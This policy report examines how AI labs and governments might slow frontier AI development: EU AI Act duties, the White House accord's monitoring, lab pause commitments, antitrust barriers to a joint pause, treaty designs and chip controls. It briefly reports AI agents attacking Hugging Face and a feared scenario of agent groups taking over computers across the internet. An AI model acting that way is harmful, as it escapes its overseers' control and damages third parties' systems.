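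Refusing the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. If Meta sells a general-purpose model in Europe, it must still document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most powerful, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply, while Meta has to justify its own method and can expect more questions.

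The Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, could be fined up to about $6 billion. Its remaining option is to keep a model out of Europe, as it did with some of its Llama models in 2024.

The White House accord has no such law behind it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, particularly to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the results. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after quite different tests. It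 also lets companies develop AI as fast as they like, which may be why Meta could sign it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies already allow for a refuser. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, the company's adoption of its own rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it weakened that promise so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

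The reason for such clauses is that safeguards prevent little misuse if an equally capable rival model has none. But the clauses can also spread one company's refusal to the rest. Suppose a sixth company releases a model without safeguards. A fifth loosens its rules in response, and a fourth then loosens its own because the fifth has. OpenAI's policy limits this by requiring the company to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

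In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out Anthropic's conditions. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic also wanted the parties to agree in advance on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. It thought pausing alone would merely change which company was in front.

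"Expect" is weaker than "promise", and Anthropic left open which companies count as near the frontier. The words "in multiple countries" matter most, because if every American company agreed to pause and every Chinese one refused, Anthropic could say its condition had not been met.

More than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made a similar point in July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that his company helped shape the wording. The letter doesn't bind any company, but it makes it harder for managers to claim that their staff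 see no danger.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled group of them might do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

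His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The Indian Express reports that he would begin with narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

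Anthropic took the first step without needing anyone else's consent. The second step needs the consent of its American rivals or a law that binds them, and the third needs the Chinese government's consent.

The other company heads accepted less than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said he agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

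Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not support a joint slowdown in his response. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy dangerous products. That is plausible when the customer bears the harm, but much less so when a model helps somebody attack a third party.

In November Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation and some unilateral measures. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He had recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO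 Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only a little. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, giving up all AI help for 14 days would lose about a week of progress. Anthropic would lose less, because it is giving up only its newest model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would likewise set it back by at most 30 to 45 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei calls it an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The six-week postponement was a larger sacrifice, but Anthropic has not promised to repeat it for later models.

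According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the outside evaluators have also had less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can be independent without government backing. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, work inside banks because the law requires it. Karpf argues that an AI evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

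### How conditional promises can start a slowdown, or prevent one

Suppose each of six companies will slow down once enough others have. The first will do so without waiting for anyone, the second needs one other company to have slowed, the third needs two, and so on up to the sixth, which needs five. The first company slows down, the second follows, and soon all six have slowed. But if the second company needs two others instead of one, only the first slows down, even though five of the six companies have the same requirements as before and none has refused outright.

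The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chains in 1978, using riots as an example. In AI, they can keep companies from slowing down even when there is no holdout to blame. They also make a first step useful even when it does little by itself, because it may be all the next company was waiting for. Altman's promise to admit evaluators came on the same day as Anthropic's. That step was easy to copy, though, and no company has yet said publicly that it will match the 14-day wait.

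The companies could avoid the problem of who goes first by making their promises depend on each other's promises instead of each other's actions. Each would commit to slow down on a fixed date if enough named companies had signed. Signing would then be safe, because no company would have to slow down if too few others signed. If the plan needed all six signatures, the sixth company could block it by refusing. Requiring only four would let the slowdown begin without that company, though it could then free ride.

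Such a promise also needs timely evidence that the others are keeping theirs, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators could provide it if they were inside all six companies rather than only two. The auditors that the White House accord requires might help, but they are supposed to check safety controls, so they may not notice that a company has sped up.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing on a pause. All four say that AI could be extremely dangerous, and they have the money and influence to work out the details. She admits that they would also need China's leader to agree, but doubts that he would be impossible to persuade. One obstacle for the American companies is that such an agreement might break the law.

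Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually apply the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to restrict output are a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement between competitors not to develop or sell new products.

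Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an accepted defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its members should not bid against one another on price, because competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people outside the market, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

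The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. Separate contracts with one shared auditor carry more risk, since one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A signed agreement to pause carries the most. To prove that an agreement existed, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause effective.

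Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of customers nationwide. They claim that the essay and the public replies to it amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

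The suit may fail, since agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is very different from agreeing to slow down. But private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if federal officials approve of a pause. The prospect of years in court could deter even a company that would probably win.

Some lawyers think the companies have more freedom than they claim. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies chose their words badly and could have announced joint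 work on safety procedures, treating slower releases as a consequence.

Sharing technical information about threats carries less risk. In 2014 US authorities said that properly designed exchanges about cyberattacks were unlikely to break competition law, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same reasoning could cover dangerous flaws in AI models. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are already working on a common scale for the severity of *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Discussions about release dates or spending on training are much closer to what the law forbids.

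Common standards carry a legal risk. Carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for this agreement. AI companies that adopted a shared safety standard would have to remain free to exceed it.

### How the government could allow a pause

The companies and their critics disagree about whether the companies need government help. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for one before starting work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

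| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department review letter | State in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan | Doesn't stop states or customers from suing |
| New official guidelines | Explain how the authorities would judge safety agreements | Courts need not follow them |
| Existing law on joint research | Ensure the rule of reason and limit damages for registered projects | May not cover an agreement to slow down |
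| Exemption passed by Congress | Protect companies from private suits as well | Could shelter ordinary collusion |
| Law requiring a pause | Replace the agreement with a legal duty | Congress has to pass it |

The Justice Department reopened its programme of business review letters in July 2026. A month later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, consider what this means for companies that rely on such advice. A pause lasting several years would need more durable protection than such a letter.

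Companies also lack official guidelines. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by summer 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Most of the competition experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, though it says it chose experts from across the political spectrum.

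Existing law on research ventures gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm advises that companies would be safer investing together in safety research while each set its own timetable, but the agreement would then no longer guarantee a slowdown.

A law that required every leading company to pause would also bind a company that had refused to take part, and companies obeying it wouldn't be conspiring with their competitors. But President Trump currently rejects such regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has been investigating OpenAI, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

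### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leaders want to keep newcomers out. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere, but notes that Amodei's proposals would make rivals adopt tests Anthropic already runs. A company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

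Whether a slowdown favours the leaders depends on its design. If all companies slow down by the same proportion, they stay in the same order, which suits whoever is in front. If a limit applies only above a certain level of capability, those behind can reach that level while the leaders wait. Anthropic's 14-day pause works in the second way, since it delays Anthropic but not its competitors. A private agreement could also lead to talks about prices or customers, which is a good reason to have officials present and publish the terms.

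Amodei's proposed law answers some of these objections. It would let states adopt stricter rules, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for mandatory testing, which would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. This weakens the claim that he wants a cartel, but large companies can still afford tests and audits more easily than small ones.

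Legislators have tried to protect small companies by applying some rules only to those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the burden. A revenue threshold could also exempt an important developer. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model near the frontier, a rule based on revenue would not cover it, but one based on the amount of computation would.

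## Whose acceptance do proposed AI treaties require, and what do they offer in return?

A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, unlike a national law, which can bind a company that refuses to slow down. Anyone drafting an AI treaty therefore has to decide which governments to start with and what would persuade them to join. Most drafters put the United States and China at the centre, but they disagree about how much say other countries should have and how easily a member should be able to leave.

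### A treaty run by two governments

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin between the United States and China, and other countries could join later. An executive council would govern it, at first with only those two countries as members. The *Summary*, a short guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that the council may never have other members.

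The council acts by consensus, so either government can block a decision. It appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the limits. Either government can also veto those changes. In an emergency the head can change a limit alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Other members would have much less say. They could suggest amendments, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but an amendment would bind every member as soon as the council agreed to it. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model, between the draft's two thresholds, would need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese.

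Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They accept that powerful countries will join only if the treaty serves their interests, and they leave the council's membership open to negotiation. Britain, France or India might well object to letting two rivals supervise their AI industries. Giving them seats on the council would address that objection, but every added seat would bring another veto.

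These vetoes matter because the limits would need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could in two years produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline. If the restrictions failed, the council would have to lower the limit, and a government that wanted stronger models could veto the change without breaking any rule.

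The draft also needs Taiwan's cooperation, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beijing would have to accept a similar arrangement for chips.

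An appendix to the draft sketches how the two governments could adopt these measures in stages. They would start by jointly promising not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or banks with AI. They would then open secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step.

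### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, is a detailed story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call the deal "Plan A" because they recommend it, but they don't predict that it will happen.

In the story, each government declares its chips and data centres, and all training of new models stops while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", a rule that every leading company must publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Each government can then see what the other side is working on and ask for a ban on anything that alarms it. Companies don't have to release their models' weights, because a secret project or a terrorist group could use them. The deal later extends to states that have major AI programmes or control parts of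 the chip supply chain.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Plan A doubts that such a treaty would survive that long, and warns that a secret project would become more dangerous the longer everyone else stood still. It proposes letting AI advance slowly under supervision while safety research gets ahead of it. Members would also give up less under this plan. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe very fast economic growth continuing throughout the slowdown.

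Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors each put the chance that it happens at between 3 and 15 per cent. They also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal, once made, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Friedman objects that a story can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. We can therefore learn something from Plan A about whether China might accept such a deal, but very little about whether the United States would.

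### Treaties that could begin without China

Scholefield and colleagues propose what they call a conditional treaty, which would not impose a permanent halt. Anyone training a model above a certain amount of computation would have to pass audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because the pause depends on what the auditors find, not on what rivals do.

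Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Those governments could start such a treaty among themselves and invite China later. Countries without a leading company would have little reason to stay out, since they would gain some protection and have almost no models to submit. The burden would fall on the United States and, if it joined, on China.

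The institutes' authority to order a pause is the hardest part to accept. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Tests can't easily prove that a model is dangerous either, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A government could therefore dispute a pause order with some justification, especially if the order came from a rival's institute. It would then have to obey the order or leave the treaty, so the exit terms would matter most just after a member had failed an audit.

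*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of leading AI models. Separately, the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project.

The countries that make chips could start this agreement without China, and every country that needed their chips would have a reason to join. China would have less reason than most, because it already faces American export controls, is building its own chip industry, and would have no place in the allied project.

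### What members would get

Apart from safety, the main benefit the draft by Scher and colleagues offers members is access to chips. Only members could own large groups of AI chips. The technical body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Members would have to use monitored sites for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners could still use their chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

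China could gain a lot from this, because the United States now restricts sales of its best chips to Chinese companies. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines. Members could sell them to one another only if the whole council agreed, so the United States could keep refusing to sell them to China. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many more. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help and then leave.

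The trailing side would also gain time. The draft's cap would prevent Chinese companies from training models large enough to overtake the best American ones, so existing American models might stay ahead for a while. But it would also prevent the United States from extending its lead, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Plan A would help the trailing side more directly by letting it see the leader's algorithms.

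A joint laboratory would give members a share in work that most of them could never do alone. Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions. In Tolga Bilge's, only the laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. The leading companies would have the most to lose, since the laboratory would take over the work that puts them ahead.

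A government offering any of these benefits has to consider whether it could take them back if the recipient cheated or left.

| Benefit | Who gains most | Can the giver take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of models over the internet | States without leading companies | Yes, at once |
| Rented time on another member's chips | States short of chips | Yes, at once |
| Delivered chips | China | Only by disabling or seizing them, though they age within a few years |
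| Machines for making chips | China | Hardly, and the factories last for many years |
| Shared research | Whoever is behind | No |
| A place in a joint laboratory | States that could not train such models alone | Partly, since their staff keep what they have learned |

The benefits that are easiest to withdraw are worth the least to China, because it has capable models of its own and renting American chips would leave it dependent on a rival that could cut it off at any time.

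### Would Washington pay what Beijing wants?

American officials describe AI as a race the United States must win. Chips and shared research would bring China closer to winning it, so the terms most likely to attract Beijing may be the hardest for Washington to accept.

Whether the United States and China could both accept a treaty depends on what they expect from a race. Suppose that a safe future with advanced AI is worth 100 points, which a treaty could divide between them in any proportion. In a race, the winner gets all 100 points unless there is a disaster, in which case both get nothing. If both governments think there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a 75 per cent chance that the United States wins if there is no disaster, the race is worth 60 points to the United States and 20 to China. Any treaty that gives the United States between 60 and 80 points, and China the rest,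 would then leave both better off than a race would.

That room disappears if the governments see little danger and each is confident of winning. Suppose both put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, but if disaster is avoided, the United States puts its chance of winning at 85 per cent and China puts its own at 40 per cent. The race now looks worth about 81 points to the United States and 38 to China. Together they would want about 119 points from a treaty, but it has only 100 to divide.

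Scher and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that racing to superintelligence is a greater risk than anything the United States would give up, and that no government would accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction in any other field. This is an argument for changing the disaster figure in the example. It may be right, but it will sway only leaders who come to believe it, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

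Plan A relies more on American strength. In its story, the United States in 2029 is well ahead in models and has far more chips, which will widen its lead. China fears falling hopelessly behind, so it accepts a deal that keeps it in contention. According to Plan A, a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States had lost its lead. The race models differ on how readily a laggard would join, but Plan A also offers the laggard the leader's research.

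As for American acceptance, the authors argue that almost everyone would be safer under Plan A, except the few people who would otherwise gain enormous power. They expect strong opposition from the leading American companies. The story doesn't show how a president would overcome that opposition, because it assumes the United States chooses well.

A treaty that both governments accept today may also later stop suiting one of them. In the first version of the example, China would settle for 20 points because it would probably lose a race. If the treaty helped China catch up, a new race would be worth 40 points to each side, and China could threaten to leave unless it got at least that much. The United States would foresee this, so it would have more reason to sign if China received its benefits in instalments, for example a batch of chips after each successful year of inspections. If China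 left early, it would keep only the chips already delivered.

### Choosing an entry-into-force clause

The fifteen articles of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues do not specify which states, or how many, must ratify it before it takes effect. Yet several deadlines run from the date it takes effect, including the 120 days that members have to find and register their chips. Negotiators would have to set the ratification requirement, and their choice would determine which states could block the treaty.

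An AI treaty could require acceptance by a set number of states, by states with a set share of computing power, or by named countries. Computing power is very unevenly distributed. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the data-centre capacity needed for AI. Very large data centres planned by the European Union and France would provide perhaps 2 per cent of the world's supply when they opened in 2027. The comparison below uses assumed shares of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for all other countries combined.

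| Who must ratify | Could it start without the United States? | Could it start without China? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any 40 states | Yes | Yes | It could bind only countries with no leading company |
| States with two-thirds of computing power | No | Yes | The United States meets the condition alone |
| States with 80 per cent | No | Yes | China could carry on training outside it |
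| States with 90 per cent | No | No | The vetoes change as countries build data centres |
| The United States and China, by name | No | No | Either can demand a high price for ratifying |
| Both, plus every major chip-making state | No | No | Each extra name adds a veto |

A simple count of states is the weakest rule. It would be enough for an agreement to report accidents, but a treaty to limit training could end up with no members that do the kind of training it limits.

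If the clause counts computing power, any threshold high enough to require China's acceptance also requires that of the United States. If the threshold is above 90 per cent, the remaining countries could also block the treaty by staying out together.

The negotiators would also have to agree on whose chips to count. American companies own data centres abroad, and a Chinese company can rent chips in South-East Asia, so each country's total depends on whether the treaty assigns chips to countries by location, owner or user. Governments may keep some of their data centres secret, and then nobody could be sure that the members had reached the threshold.

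A count of computing power also gives too little weight to suppliers. The Netherlands has few AI chips, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Under the 90 per cent rule, the United States and China could bring the treaty into force without the Netherlands. Naming the Netherlands as a required party would solve this but give the Dutch parliament a veto. If negotiators also named every country that mattered a little, they could end up with a list like the 44 states of the Comprehensive Test Ban.

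For a limit on training, the best of these rules seems to be the one that names only the United States and China. Either country could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, which would give both of them bargaining power but also protect whichever ratified first. The US Senate, for example, could approve the treaty knowing that American companies would not have to stop until China was bound too.

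Different duties could also start at different times. Accident reporting could begin once any ten states had ratified, chip tracking once the main suppliers had, and limits on training once both powers had. A holdout could then delay the limits without stopping the preparations for them. This follows Barrett's advice on climate treaties.

The clause should also cover what happens if a named state leaves. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because it loses members it needed to take effect, unless its text provides for this. If the United States withdrew, China would still be bound by the limits on training until it withdrew too. China would probably insist on a rule that suspended the limits as soon as either country left.

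### Leaving the treaty when an outsider catches up

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and declare that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months it must disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or move them abroad to a place the council controls. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. After leaving, the former member would face the same measures as any other outsider.

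A government determined to leave the agreement might keep its chips and expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. They also suggest putting data centres in other countries, where members could seize them if the owner left.

Plan A uses this last idea. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal broke down, each government would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could take them. The deal would also need the consent of Canada and Mongolia, which would receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy.

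Finke would make leaving much quicker, requiring only four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider that was once far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but Finke uses the record for a leading data centre, which is about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about a quarter had notice periods shorter than four months.

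Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January, finishes at the end of April and trains its model until the end of July. A member that gives notice on 1 February is free to respond on 1 June, two months before the outsider's model is ready. If the member doesn't detect the construction until late April and gives notice on 1 May, it is free to respond on 1 September, a month after the model is ready. Under a 12-month notice period, even a member that gave notice on 1 February would have to wait until the following February.

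Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If members could track chips well, they would see the danger sooner and could accept a longer notice period. If the limit on training were lower, they would need a shorter one, because an outsider could reach the limit with a smaller data centre. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. By their figures, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach it, so 1,600 would take about a week. An outsider that already had 1,600 chips could reach the limit before any notice period was useful.

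This helps explain why the two exit rules differ so much. Finke's rule lets members drop their limits and race the outsider. Under Scher and colleagues' terms, a state would have to give up its chips before leaving, so it couldn't race, and the members would have to stop the outsider some other way. A short notice period also helps a dishonest member, which could prepare in secret and leave the others only four months to react.

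Without an exit clause, a member would probably have to rely on the law of changed circumstances to withdraw. The change must be unforeseen, remove an essential basis of the members' consent, and radically alter the duties they still have to perform. Members could state in the treaty that they accept its limits only because no outsider is close to catching up. That would help show that their lead was an essential basis of their consent, but it would also prove they had foreseen that an outsider might catch up.

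Members can also end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, or set an end date in advance. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A government that doubts the danger would risk less by joining for five years than by joining permanently. But companies that expected no renewal could spend the final year preparing much larger training runs to start when the limits expired.

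## What can the willing do if a leading government still refuses?

A fixed term or an easy exit won't persuade a government that objects to any limit. The governments that still want an agreement can go ahead with narrower duties, deny chips to the holdout, close their markets to it, threaten its AI projects, or prepare for the day it succeeds. They can also combine these options.

The holdout could be the United States, which has more AI chips than all other countries combined. Most proposals for dealing with a holdout assume that it is weaker than the coalition of willing states. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the United States should refuse formal limits. It says AI safety treaties will never bind authoritarian governments, which would use any American restraint to catch up or pull ahead.

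| Option | If the United States refuses | If China refuses | If a smaller state refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower duties | Possible, but American companies hold much of the evidence | Possible | Easy |
| Denying chips | Very weak | Slows China without stopping it | Strong, unless the state already has chips |
| Closing markets | Weak | Hurts companies, but hardly affects military AI | Strong |
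| Sabotage or force | Few states could threaten it, at great risk | Few states could threaten it, at great risk | Possible, unless it has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally |
| Defences | Useful against attackers, not against superintelligence | The same | The same |

### Going ahead with narrower duties

The easiest course is to start with the commitments that lose the least value if a leading government refuses to join. Willing governments could exchange accident reports, test models together and share safety research, and leave limits on training for later. The US-China channel for AI incidents, described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), is one such commitment, and neither government had to accept a limit on training to agree to it.

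How much the members can learn about models developed outside the agreement depends on which country stays out. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign testers can examine those models without anyone's permission. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. If the United States refused to take part, other governments could still pay to use a released model, but they would need the company's consent to test one that it used only internally. McBride and Thierer recall that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their technology.

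Even with access, testers can't yet prove much. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can considerably alter a model's score, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to identify what evidence would persuade officials to act, then design tests that could produce it. One example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Researchers would have to replace the dangerous steps with harmless ones, which would make the result less conclusive.

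Such evidence matters because a convincing test might persuade a government that refuses because it thinks the danger is imaginary. Better terms or threats won't change that belief. The members also have good reason to give the holdout their safety research for free, since they are safer if its models are safe too. They would have to leave out any methods that also make models more capable.

Narrower duties do not slow the holdout. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the members might gain only an earlier warning that a company outside their agreement was close to building one.

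### Who controls the chips

A coalition could try to slow the holdout by refusing to sell it AI chips. Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team rely heavily on this option in their draft treaty because so few companies can make the chips.

| Stage | Main companies | Home country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Manufacture of the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
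| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

A holdout that lost access to all of these suppliers would have to replace every stage, because a processor is of little use for training without fast memory. But a coalition needs nearly all the suppliers to take part. If South Korea kept selling memory, the holdout would have one fewer stage to replace. Chung, a former American intelligence officer, writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States and its allies control virtually every critical stage. The MIRI team thinks a coalition that also included China could make it almost impossible for any other country to produce the best AI chips.

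### What controls on China have achieved

The best evidence comes from China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. Its aim was to stay ahead rather than to enforce a treaty.

The controls have left China short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counted smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, estimated that China could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 per cent (range 9 to 24 per cent) of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million.

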